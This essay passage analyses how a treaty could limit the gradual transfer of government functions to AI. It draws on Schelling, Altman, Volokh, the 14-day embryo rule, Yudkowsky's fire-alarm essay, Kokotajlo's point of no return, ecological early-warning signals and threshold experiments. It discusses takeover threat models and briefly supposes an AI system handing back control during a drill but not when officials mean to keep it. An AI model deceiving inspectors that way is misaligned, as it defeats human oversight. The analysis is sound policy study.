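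Schelling adds that salami tactics do not always work. The Soviet Union, for example, increased its military presence in Cuba for a long time before it went too far. He also suggests that a government can discourage small breaches by reacting harshly to a few of them, unpredictably, even when it doesn't have to. Suppose the signatories punish each small breach severely with a probability of 5 per cent. A ministry that commits 20 small breaches then has a 64 per cent chance of being punished at least once, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ is about 0.64. But the signatories would have to impose a heavy penalty for something trivial. The government they punished would call this unreasonable, and other governments might agree.

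### Lines that both sides can see

In *The Idiom of Military Action*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling asks why armies that hate each other still observe certain limits. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. "No gas" is a simple rule, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom that enemies barely in contact could not have settled. The same applies to nuclear weapons. If ten are acceptable, he asks, why not eleven, twenty or a hundred?

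Lines of this kind are focal points, choices that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to pick them too. Schelling suggests an exercise in which two people who can't communicate each propose a limit on nuclear weapons, and succeed only if they propose the same one. Few pairs would agree on a limit such as "no more than 37". In the Korean War, American aircraft did not bomb beyond the Yalu River, the border with China. An airfield just north of the river differed little in military terms from one just south of it, but bombing the northern one would have looked like the start of a different war.

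Schelling adds that for a line to last, each side must be able to enforce it on its own people, which is why a river works better than an arbitrary line on a pilot's map. Crossing the line should also be conspicuous. Both requirements favour differences of kind over differences of degree. China entered the Korean War in force, and Schelling doubts that anyone would have believed in a Chinese limit of two divisions, because a third could always make a difference.

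On this account a ban on AI voters resembles "no gas" and a limit of 40 transfers resembles "ten nuclear weapons", though the comparison is a little unfair to the limit. Schelling was describing tacit bargaining, in which each side shows by its conduct what it will accept, and he allows that negotiators with enough time and lawyers could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. The drafters of a moratorium would have enough of both. But after a suspected breach, each government would have to decide quickly whether the others considered it serious, and the bargaining would again be largely tacit.

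A conspicuous line may also be in the wrong place. The Yalu had little tactical importance, and a ban on AI voters would not stop a country from handing the security of its computer networks to AI. Drafters who followed Schelling would have to draw the line at a difference in kind that comes before the danger, and they might not find one.

Breaking one line can weaken others. Schelling points out that the United States could not let the Soviet Union have California and still persuade it that Texas was out of reach. If the signatories ignored a 41st transfer, a government might reasonably doubt that they would do anything about AI voters. The drafters could reduce this risk by putting the two prohibitions in separate agreements, with separate penalties, so that a breach of the more arbitrary one would give governments less reason to doubt that the other would be enforced.

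### Taking first and betting on restraint

The political scientist Dan Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, imagines an armed robber who wants a rich man's wallet. The robber can shoot the man and take it, threaten him until he hands it over, or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back. Grabbing the wallet is a fait accompli, in which someone takes a limited gain without permission and hopes the other side will give in rather than escalate.

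States have often used this method. According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory* (2018), Altman counted 112 land grabs by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016. He found only 13 cases in which a threat made a state cede territory. The Dickey Center at Dartmouth, describing his newer book, counts 175 attempted conquests of all kinds from 1918 to 2024. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, but small seizures have continued.

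Island seizures are an especially discouraging precedent for anyone who relies on a treaty. Altman found 36 of them since 1918, and only one, the seizure of the Falklands, led to war. No third country fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. A moratorium would rely on third countries even more than borders do, because there is no obvious foreign victim when a government hands its own ports over to AI.

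Such a government could transfer the ports over a holiday weekend, dismiss the staff, and inform the other signatories on Monday. The signatories would then have to make it reverse what it had done, when before the weekend they only had to deter it. Schelling calls forcing such a reversal compellence and considers it harder than deterrence. A state can deter by making a threat and waiting, but to compel it has to act first and specify what the other side must undo, how much of it, and by when.

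Altman's doctoral dissertation, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), argues that states in a crisis often look for weak places in each other's red lines, where they can advance without attacking. It identifies four weaknesses. In the terms of his later article *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), a red line may be arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. A moratorium could have all of them:

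- **Arbitrary:** there is no obvious reason why the line is here and not slightly further on. A limit of 40 transfers has this fault.
- **Imprecise:** nobody is sure which acts cross it, as with a ban on "significant" transfers.
- **Incomplete:** it leaves a way round. A ban on AI ministers does not cover an AI adviser who writes every decision that a human minister signs.
- **Unverifiable:** other states can't tell whether anyone has crossed it. They could not check a rule that officials must use their own judgement.

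Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that the United States and China deter each other from dangerous AI development by threatening sabotage. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the scheme's red lines are unclear and that neither side could monitor them.

The dissertation tests the theory on the Berlin blockade, the Cuban missile crisis and the record of land grabs since 1918. Two-thirds of the land grabs targeted grey areas, meaning stretches of disputed border or islands awkwardly placed between two countries. How much this proves depends on how common grey areas are. If they made up a tenth of the places a state might have seized, a grey area was 18 times as likely to be a target as anywhere else, but if they made up half, it was only twice as likely. The count also leaves out seizures that a clear line prevented.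 The evidence therefore supports precision in a treaty but does not show how much protection precision would give.

Precision would not be enough either. Altman and Powers (2022) warn in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, although they don't think states should give up red lines. Altman thinks a tripwire is often the best way to deter a fait accompli. The Western troops who served as one in Cold War Berlin were too few to hold the city, but an attacker would have had to fight them first. Signatories could create a similar tripwire by posting their own staff in each other's ports, tax offices and military headquarters. A government would then have to expel foreign officials to complete a forbidden transfer, and everyone would notice. But few armies would welcome foreign staff in their headquarters, and Altman warns that setting up a tripwire can itself provoke the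 other side.

### Precedents and slippery slopes

Schelling thought a forbidden weapon would be easier to use the second time than the first. Precedents can also strengthen a line. He argued that the decision not to use nuclear weapons in Korea made later use harder, and that a government that wanted to stay free to use them would have had good reason to use one there even without military need. For the same reason, a ministry that expected to make a 41st transfer one day would benefit from getting a small exception approved now, even if the exception saved it nothing.

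Frederick Schauer examined this kind of reasoning in *Slippery Slopes* (1985). People who make a slippery slope argument concede that the decision now on the table, the "instant case", is harmless by itself, but object that it makes a later "danger case" more likely. Schauer argues that this is a prediction about how people will behave, so vagueness alone does not support it. They have to explain why later decision-makers will fail to act on the difference between the two cases, even though they will be able to see it.

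Schauer observes that almost any slippery slope argument can also run in reverse, as the sorites argument can. Forbidding AI to decide parking fines might lead by small steps to a ban on spellcheckers. A slippery slope argument works only if later mistakes are more likely in one direction than the other. In the handover series, the mistakes probably lean towards handing over too much, because each transfer saves ministries money and earns companies money, while hardly anyone profits from banning a spellchecker.

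The legal scholar Eugene Volokh supplied the explanations Schauer had asked for. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) describes several ways one decision can lead other people to make a second decision that supporters of the first never wanted.

The simplest way a line weakens is that crossing it becomes cheaper. Once a city has bought cameras to catch drivers who run red lights, using them to watch pedestrians costs little more. If a country built a secure identity register so that AI systems could sign contracts, it would already have most of what it needed to give them votes. Problems with enforcement can also weaken a line, because people who accept a mild law may demand a stronger one when others evade it. Similarly, a government might let AI systems trade shares under human supervision, find that the supervisors are too slow, and hand the supervision to AI as well.

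Equality produces a stranger result. Suppose a parliament of 100 members has to choose who may vote: only people with biological brains, also people who have uploaded their minds to computers, or all digital minds. The members rank the options as follows:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Uploaded people too | Biological people only | All digital minds |
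| 25 | All digital minds | Uploaded people too | Biological people only |
| 30 | Biological people only | All digital minds | Uploaded people too |
| 15 | Biological people only | Uploaded people too | All digital minds |

The 30 members in the third row would prefer that no machine vote, but they think that if some digital minds can vote, it is unjust to exclude the others. Parliament gives uploaded people the vote by 55 to 45, then extends it to all digital minds by the same margin. Yet 75 of the 100 members would rather have only biological voters than this result. Ordinarily they could vote to go back, but they may not be able to once the new voters have elected a parliament of their own.

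That last step is what Volokh calls a political power slippery slope, in which the first decision changes who can influence the second. Momentum is a milder version, in which a victory attracts donors and volunteers to a movement while its opponents begin to think that resistance is pointless. A company that won legal personality for its AI system in one country could expect both effects elsewhere.

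Other mechanisms work through people's opinions. Many people take the law as evidence of what is right, so if courts allowed AI systems to own property, some citizens would come to regard them as persons. Judges likewise extend the reasoning of an earlier judgment to facts that its author never considered. Volokh also describes a tolerance for small changes, since voters and journalists have limited time and a person who objects to the 23rd transfer risks looking like a fanatic. Salami slicing deliberately exploits this tolerance, but the tolerance can do damage even when nobody is exploiting it.

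Volokh notes that fear of a slippery slope can also lead people to oppose changes they want. In the parliament above, the 30 members in the first row could foresee the second vote and therefore oppose letting uploaded people vote, even though they favour that reform. They could support the reform if a treaty reliably ruled out votes for all other digital minds. Volokh similarly argues that gun owners might accept registration more readily if a strong constitutional right protected their guns from confiscation. So a bright line further down the slope can make people more willing to allow small steps above it.

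Critics usually reply that people assert slippery slopes far more often than they demonstrate them. Volokh shows how one decision could lead to another, but he does not measure how often this happens. Most countries that lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 have left it there, and none has extended the vote to young children.

Researchers can sometimes test a slippery-slope prediction. Opponents of legal euthanasia in the Netherlands predicted that doctors would begin to end the lives of patients who had not asked for it. *End-of-Life Practices in the Netherlands under the Euthanasia Act* (van der Heide et al., 2007) reports survey estimates that such cases fell from 0.8 per cent of all deaths in 1990 to 0.4 per cent in 2005, three years after the Act took effect. That prediction failed, although Dutch practice has since widened in other ways, including more cases of dementia and psychiatric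 illness. The surveys began after Dutch courts had started to tolerate euthanasia, so they can't show what happened when that tolerance began.

No comparable record exists for handing public decisions to AI, so a commission that refused the first transfer on the strength of Volokh's list would be guessing. The guess is better for some transfers than others. Giving the vote to a few AI systems could lead to giving it to many, because the first systems could vote to extend it, but that explanation does not apply to letting AI write bus timetables.

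### Judges whose standards move

A line can also weaken when the people who apply it gradually come to see cases differently. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Francesca Gino and Max Bazerman reported four laboratory experiments on how people judge others' honesty. In the basic design, participants approved or rejected someone else's estimates of how much money was in a series of jars. Some participants saw the estimates rise by small amounts until they were badly inflated, while others saw honest estimates for a while and then a sudden jump to the inflated level. Participants who saw the gradual rise were more likely to approve the inflated estimates, and Gino and Bazerman concluded that this was partly because those participants hadn't noticed the change.

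If commissions behave the same way, gradual transfers will make them laxer. But the participants were judging coins in jars, not public policy. Harvard also revoked Gino's tenure in 2025, after an investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in four papers, which she denies. The 2009 paper was not one of them, but independent replications would be more valuable than usual.

*Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, found that the boundary of a category can shift in either direction. Participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other that share fell from 50 per cent to 6 per cent after the first few hundred dots. As blue dots became rare, the second group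 began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect persisted when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when participants were offered money for staying consistent.

Two further experiments more closely resemble decisions under a moratorium. In one, participants looked for threatening faces, and in the other they decided whether proposed scientific studies were ethical enough to go ahead. When the researchers showed fewer clearly unethical proposals, participants began to reject ambiguous ones they would have accepted before.

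This result predicts that judges would become stricter if a moratorium worked. If governments stopped proposing to hand over armies and courts, inspectors might come to treat an AI system for hospital rotas as a serious threat. States might then abandon the agreement as unreasonable, which would be a different failure from slow surrender. But when Levari and colleagues made blue dots *more* common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue. A commission that saw bolder applications every year would therefore tend to become laxer, as Gino and Bazerman's results also suggest.

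Later studies have replicated the effect but also found limits to it. *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions* (Lyu et al., 2021) found that the effect depends on whether people learn if they were right. Without feedback, participants broadened what they counted as a target when targets were rare, as in the original study, but with feedback they tended to miss rare targets, as airport baggage screeners may do. A commission would seldom learn whether a transfer it had approved was dangerous, so the original result seems the better guide to how it would judge.

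Levari (2022) suggests in *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* that people judge each item partly by where it falls among the items they have seen recently. A commission could therefore counter this effect by rereading a fixed set of old cases, including some flagrant ones, before each decision. A numerical limit is less exposed to the effect, because 41 is more than 40 regardless of which cases the commission has seen recently, but someone may still have to judge whether an area counts as transferred, and that judgement can shift in the same way.

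### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit on embryo research is a bright line on a continuum, and its history is long enough to compare with these predictions. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists not keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979, and at least a dozen countries have since put it into law.

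Warnock's committee accepted that an embryo develops continuously, and that no single stage in its biology marks the point after which research becomes wrong. It still thought the law needed a precise limit "to allay public anxiety". Day 14 had some biological basis. At about that time a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, which marks the beginning of the body's main axis, and after that the embryo can no longer split into twins. But the committee set its limit in days, partly because officials can count days without having to interpret an embryo. Warnock later defended the rule by arguing that only a fixed limit can block a slippery slope.

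The 14-day limit may have made research possible as well as restricting it. In 1985 the House of Commons supported a bill to ban embryo research by 238 votes to 66, though the bill ran out of time. In 1990 it voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence up to day 14. Scientists had campaigned hard in between, so the limit does not fully explain the change. Still, Volokh's account would predict such a change, since people who feared research on older embryos could now support research on younger ones.

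For the next quarter of a century hardly anyone had a reason to break the rule, because nobody knew how to keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. In 2016 research groups in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days, and stopped because of the limit. That year some scientists and ethicists began to call for a longer limit. So we can learn little from the 32 years between Warnock's report and 2016 about whether the line could withstand pressure.

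In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, a professional body whose guidelines many institutions follow, removed the culture of embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion rather than setting a new limit, and said that where the public and the law supported longer culture, a specialised review could decide whether a particular study justified it. The guidelines had moved from a bright line towards case-by-case approval. National laws did not change as a result, so British scientists still had to stop at day 14.

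Others have proposed moving the line to a later fixed point. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses British research, backed the same limit in 2024. The reasoning is that many miscarriages and birth defects begin in the third and fourth weeks, which scientists can hardly study at present. After about 28 days, they can often use tissue from terminated pregnancies instead.

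There is little sign of salami slicing in this history. Laboratories did not keep embryos for 15 days, call it a mistake, and then try 16. The British and Dutch bodies published their reasons before anyone had crossed the line, and they proposed one large step to a new fixed limit. Erosion better describes what happened to the professional guidelines. The people who wrote them came largely from the field the limit restrained, and they removed the prohibition five years after it first hindered their field's research.

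The timing is hard to interpret because it fits two explanations. A cynic would say that scientists respected the limit only as long as they gave up nothing by doing so. A defender would say that nobody revises a rule before there is something to gain, and that longer culture offered real medical knowledge only after 2016. The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if one of the reviewing bodies had looked at the same evidence and decided to keep the limit at 14 days.

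Precedent has had some influence, but more on what scientists may do within the 14 days than on the limit itself. The 1990 Act allowed research mainly into infertility, miscarriage, contraception and inherited disease. Parliament added other serious diseases in 2001, and in 2008 it allowed embryos that combine human and animal material. The line was also incomplete, in Altman's terms. Scientists have learned to build embryo-like structures from stem cells, and these are not embryos in the sense used in most of the laws, so a laboratory might grow them past the equivalent of day 14 without breaking the rule.

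A move to 28 days would also set a precedent. Someone who wanted 42 days could point out that the limit had already moved once without disaster. Supporters of 28 days can answer that the scientific case is weaker after that point because other tissue becomes available, which gives them a better reason to stop there than the number alone would. If they were wrong, Parliament could restore the old limit the following year, because embryo research doesn't weaken Parliament. But a government that raised its limit on AI transfers from 40 to 80 might not be able to lower it again, because the additional transfers could weaken the government itself.

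## Whether the threshold can be recognised only after it is crossed

A moratorium could do without fixed limits if people could see a loss of control coming, because each country could keep handing areas over to AI and stop just in time. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction from AI?* (2024), by Charbel-Raphaël and cozyfractal, opens with a verse by Camille Berger that expresses the fear that people will recognise the line only after crossing it. In the verse, a boy asks his father where the line is that ends everything good, and the father answers that it is "just behind".

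People who think the threshold will show only in hindsight may mean any of three things:

- Nobody has found a test that shows when a country is close to losing control.
- Whether a country has passed the point of no return depends on what happens later, so no present fact can settle it.
- Losing control impairs the people who would have to notice it, because by then they rely on AI for advice.

These claims call for different remedies. Research might produce a test, but no measurement today can settle a question that depends on the future. Even a perfect test would be useless to officials who could no longer understand its results.

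### Why no sign works as an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), argues that people will never agree on a sign that AI with general human abilities is close. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had eight groups of three students fill in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the groups did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, a student alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but only 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

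Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting their time. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He expects plenty of signs that general AI is close but nothing that works like an alarm, because someone will always be able to explain each sign away. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people learned more about how easy chess was for a machine than about how close general AI was.

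*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* adds that people have proposed Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that general AI was near. AI systems have since managed all four, but without wide agreement that general AI was near. The handover series would lead to the same argument. If AI took over tax assessment and nothing went wrong, a campaigner could say that humans no longer governed taxation, and the ministry could reply that assessing tax had only ever been clerical work.

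Experts may not see a change coming either. Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. These are well-known errors, and Yudkowsky doesn't count the times experts said "decades" and were right. His better evidence is a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. One group, asked when machines would outdo people at every *task*, gave an even chance of it happening within 44 years. Another group, asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, gave an even chance within 121 years. One reader pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have pushed their estimate later. Even so, forecasts that differ by 77 years depending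 on how the question is asked are a poor basis for deciding when to stop.

Yudkowsky was writing about the arrival of a technology, not the loss of political control, and he explains why no alarm exists without showing that nobody could make one. Another reader observed that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that people could train themselves to respond to a fairly arbitrary advance in AI. A treaty could set such a trigger. A limit of 40 transfers would not have to be good evidence of danger, any more than a fire alarm is good evidence of fire, as long as every government knew that the others would react to the 41st. So the essay gives a reason to agree on a line early. It concludes, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), that people can act without an alarm or wait until it is "too late to help much".

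Making an alarm accurate would be harder. Buildings burn down often enough for engineers to know that smoke detectors work. There is no record of countries losing control to AI, so nobody can check a proposed alarm against past cases. Yudkowsky remarks that a thousand Earths might supply the statistics. AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but those tests don't measure whether a country could still govern itself without the model.

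### A date that depends on later events

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, the day on which people who want to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to make it safe and rivals will soon release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems make so much money that nobody can win a vote to keep them out of positions of power.

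Under this definition, whether a country has crossed the threshold depends on what it does later. Suppose a country has just made its 57th transfer. It may later elect a government that spends five years retraining officials and takes 30 areas back, or one that does neither while the last experienced officials retire. The country is the same today in either case, so an inspector could not tell today whether the 57th transfer crossed the threshold. Historians could say so afterwards, just as they can say that the Thirty Years War began in 1618, which nobody could have known at the time.

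A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay objected that there is no such date to discover, because a point of no return exists only relative to some means of rescue. The commenter gave the example of a falling ball. If one net can catch the ball during the first five seconds of its fall, a net that can stop twice the momentum can catch it during the first ten, so it makes no sense to ask when the ball became unstoppable without specifying a net. The commenter added that if we count everything anyone might have done, humanity lost much of its influence over AI long ago, for instance when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything in 1960 to work on the problem. Someone else suggested 1837, because Charles Babbage could have kept quiet about his computing machine.

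Kokotajlo agreed that the point of no return is relative to a group of people and what they can do. He avoids dates like 1837 by measuring from the influence people have now, so the point always lies ahead. But a monitoring commission that had lost nine-tenths of its influence, and measured from what was left, would still report that the point was in the future. To account for the loss, it would have to measure from the influence it had on a fixed date, such as the day the treaty took effect.

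A moratorium could avoid this problem by defining the threshold by whether a country could recover its powers under stated conditions. Nobody can know today whether a country *will* recover them, but whether it could do so within two years, with the staff and equipment it already has, depends mostly on present facts that inspectors can check. Inspectors could not check everything, because an AI system that hands back control during a drill might not do so if officials meant to keep it.

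### Judges who depend on what they judge

Kokotajlo gives a third example of a point of no return, in which AI is very capable at persuasion but not at much else. Factions with money and data use it so well that political debate breaks down, and governments can no longer take the risk from AI seriously. He adds that people who worry about AI might also become worse at finding out what is true.

A commission that judges transfers to AI case by case could lose the ability to tell whether its own judgement is sound. After dozens of transfers, its members might read AI summaries of the evidence, check them against AI statistics, and hear from citizens who get their news from AI. They would say their judgement was sound if it was, and probably also if it wasn't, so their answer would be weak evidence either way.

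Pilots face a small-scale version of this problem. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, and a pilot can feel well while making dangerous mistakes. American rules therefore require the crew to use oxygen whenever the cabin's effective altitude is above 14,000 feet, however they feel. Some people could manage without it at 14,500 feet, but the rule means that nobody has to judge this when they may already be short of oxygen. This is a strong argument for bright lines. The comparison fails in one respect, because lack of oxygen does not affect the altimeter, whereas AI systems might also be running the instruments in a late stage of the handover series.

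The claim is less convincing about the early stages. People can detect a decline in their own abilities if they set the test beforehand. An international survey of adult skills found that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023. Literacy differs from political judgement, but a commission could test its judgement in a similar way. If it already reread a fixed set of old cases to keep its standards steady, it could also have a new panel decide them without AI every few years and compare the results. AI advice may also improve judgement, as calculators improve arithmetic. Relying on it becomes dangerous when nobody can check it independently. Kokotajlo describes how a society could reach that stage, but he offers no evidence about how much reliance on AI it would take.

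### What ecologists have learned about early warnings

Lakes, fisheries and climates can also change suddenly after years of slow pressure. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that many such systems show similar warning signs beforehand. A system near a tipping point tends to recover more slowly from small disturbances, which scientists call critical slowing down.

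A simple equation from the review shows why. Let *x* be the state of a system, such as the amount of fish in a lake. Let *a* be the level to which it normally returns and *b* a higher level beyond which it runs away. Suppose it changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = γ(*x* − *a*)(*x* − *b*)

where γ sets the speed. A small disturbance from *a* then shrinks at a rate of γ(*b* − *a*), so recovery slows as the two levels approach each other. With γ = 1 and a gap of 1, a disturbance falls to 37 per cent of its original size in one unit of time. With a gap of 0.1, it takes ten units.

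Observers can notice this without disturbing the system, because weather and chance events already disturb it. When a system recovers slowly, the effects of each shock last longer, so successive readings become more alike and the effects add up. If equal random shocks arrive once per unit of time, narrowing the gap from 1 to 0.1 raises the correlation between one reading and the next from 0.37 to 0.90 and makes the variance almost five times as large.

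Scheffer and colleagues report that researchers found rising correlation before all eight of the abrupt shifts they examined in the Earth's ancient climate. For *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) added top predators to a lake over three years and compared it with a neighbouring lake. They saw warning signals more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The change had already started by then, however, so the warning may have come too late to prevent it.

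A government could look for the same pattern by recording how long officials took to restore normal service each time an AI system failed. If they took a day at the time of the tenth transfer and a month by the 40th, human government would be recovering more slowly from shocks, regardless of who was formally responsible.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) explain how such evidence can mislead. They draw a comparison with a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description. The state's supreme court reversed the conviction in 1968, because in a city of millions several innocent people might match. Ecologists make a similar mistake if they study only systems that collapsed and find a "warning" before each collapse. Boettiger and Hastings simulated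 populations in conditions that never got worse. By chance, 266 out of 1,000 still died out, and many of these showed rising variance or correlation just beforehand, because a run of bad luck that carries a population toward extinction looks much like a loss of resilience.

Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, accept that purely random collapses may never be detectable in advance. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of someone who rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. They should always expect to need another 20 rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. If each transfer had a 1 in 20 chance of ending human control, a country that had made 30 transfers safely would have learned nothing about the 31st.

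Even when a warning exists, it is hard to pick out. In a simulation for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), tests set to catch 90 per cent of approaching collapses gave false alarms in 49 or 55 per cent of the stable cases, depending on the method. If inspectors applied the better test to 1,000 public services, 50 of which were close to failing without AI, they would catch 45 of the 50 but also raise about 466 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eleven would be genuine.

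An alarm from such a test could still justify a pause, since a needless pause does little harm compared with a permanent loss. But the absence of an alarm would be a bad reason to go on, because the test would miss one real danger in ten even if nobody tried to defeat it, and somebody might. Scheffer and colleagues note that when traders discover a pattern in financial markets, they exploit it until it disappears. A ministry that knew inspectors were timing its recovery from failures could keep a few experienced officials solely to speed up those recoveries.

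Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments on many copies of a system, which avoid the problem of selection. Fifty countries at different stages of the handover series might not count as separate copies if they all used AI systems from the same two or three companies. Like 50 bays of one lake, they might all fail together.

### Stopping at the safe end

People can draw a line without knowing where the threshold is, if they know roughly which levels are safe. A group of scientists led by Johan Rockström did this in 2009 when they proposed "planetary boundaries", limits on human pressure on the Earth. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) cites their boundary for carbon dioxide. The group thought that the polar ice sheets would become unstable at some concentration between 350 and 550 parts per million, so they set the boundary at 350, the safe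 end of the range. The concentration had already passed 350 in the late 1980s, which shows that people can draw even a cautious line after they have crossed it.

The earlier argument for a cautious limit on transfers used the same reasoning, and a formula makes it more general. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100 transfers. Each transfer brings a gain of *b*, and crossing the threshold brings a loss of *D*. A country that stops at 60 runs no risk. If it stops at some higher number *n*, its chance of having crossed is (*n* − 60)/40, so on average it can expect

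*bn* − *D*(*n* − 60)/40

Each transfer after the 60th adds *b* to the expected result and subtracts *D*/40, so the country should stop at 60 if *D*/40 is greater than *b* and go all the way to 100 if it is less. On these assumptions, it is never best to stop somewhere in between.

For example, suppose each transfer is worth €1 billion in total and losing human control would cost €1,000 billion. Each transfer after the 60th adds €1 billion in gains but €25 billion in expected losses. A country that stops at 60 gains €60 billion. If it continues to 70, it gains €70 billion but has a one-in-four chance of losing €1,000 billion, which gives an expected net loss of €180 billion.

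Drafters therefore do not need to agree on *D*, as long as they agree that human control is worth more than the last 40 transfers combined. Someone like Adelstein might deny this, but his objection would be about whether losing control is a loss, and it would be the same if everyone knew exactly where the threshold was.

The result also does not depend much on every number being equally likely. If 80 is instead the most likely threshold, and the probability falls linearly to zero at 60 and 100, the first few transfers after the 60th are safer. But the added risk still outweighs the gain before the 61st transfer is complete if the loss is €1,000 billion, and at 64 transfers if it is €100 billion.

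### If crossings are visible, or the range is unknown

Even if a country would notice at once when it crossed the threshold, going beyond 60 would be safe only if it could then go back. Each safe transfer also raises the chance that the next one will cross the threshold. The 61st has a 1 in 40 chance of crossing it, but if the country gets to 80 safely, the threshold must lie in the remaining 20, so the 81st has a 1 in 20 chance.

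The answer changes if people can both see a crossing and undo it. Suppose a country would notice the loss of control immediately and could reverse the last transfer for €5 billion. It could continue until it crossed the threshold, then reverse the last transfer and stop. On average it would keep about 20 more transfers, worth €20 billion, than if it had stopped at 60. After paying for the reversal it would be about €15 billion better off, so learning by trial would be a better policy than a fixed limit of 60.

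How much a country can safely leave to trial and error therefore depends on timing. If it would take two years to notice that officials no longer controlled an area, and three years to train new ones, recovery must stay possible for at least five years after the threshold is crossed. Bus timetables probably meet that condition, but network security may not, since AI systems that controlled a country's computer networks could prevent the recovery.

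The decision is harder when the drafters do not trust the range. Suppose they think there is a 90 per cent chance that the threshold lies between 60 and 100, and a 10 per cent chance that they have misunderstood the problem and it lies between 20 and 60. Every transfer from the 21st to the 60th then carries a 1 in 400 chance of disaster. If a disaster would lose €1,000 billion, each of these transfers has an expected loss of €2.5 billion for a gain of €1 billion, so the country should stop at 20. On these figures, the line moves from 60 to 20 if the drafters put the chance that they have misunderstood the problem above 4 per cent.

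Drafters can keep lowering the limit for as long as someone can think of another reason for doubt. If people count the loss as infinite, the slightest suspicion that the first transfer is dangerous is enough to forbid it, and the method no longer distinguishes reasonable worries from fanciful ones. Experience offers one way to stop lowering the limit. If several countries have handed over 20 areas, run them with AI for some years and then taken them back, that is direct evidence that a country at 20 can still return. Such evidence would give the drafters a range whose lower end they had some reason to trust, though it would not reveal the threshold itself.

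### Whether states would stop there

The calculation so far assumes a single decision-maker. Barrett and Dannenberg studied what happens when many parties share a threshold and each would like the others to make the sacrifice. In their 2012 experiment, 400 German students played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

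When the players knew that the group needed exactly 150 chips, eight of the ten groups succeeded. In each of the two that failed, one player had badly broken a pledge. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, since all ten groups succeeded when it could be anything from €10 to €20. But cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips. Groups proposed a higher target on average, 166 chips instead of 152, but bought only 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance of it.

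The players' incentives explain most of this. If everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and the others have bought 135, a player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves about €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying one chip fewer still saves about €1 but adds only a 1 per cent chance of losing €15, an expected loss of €0.15. All ten players can make the same calculation, and the group fails.

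A chip from the expensive set costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns back. It is worth buying only if it reduces the expected loss by at least that much, which requires a range no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five ranges:

| Chips needed | Expected loss avoided by one more chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought as many chips as they had pledged |
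|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last chip | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

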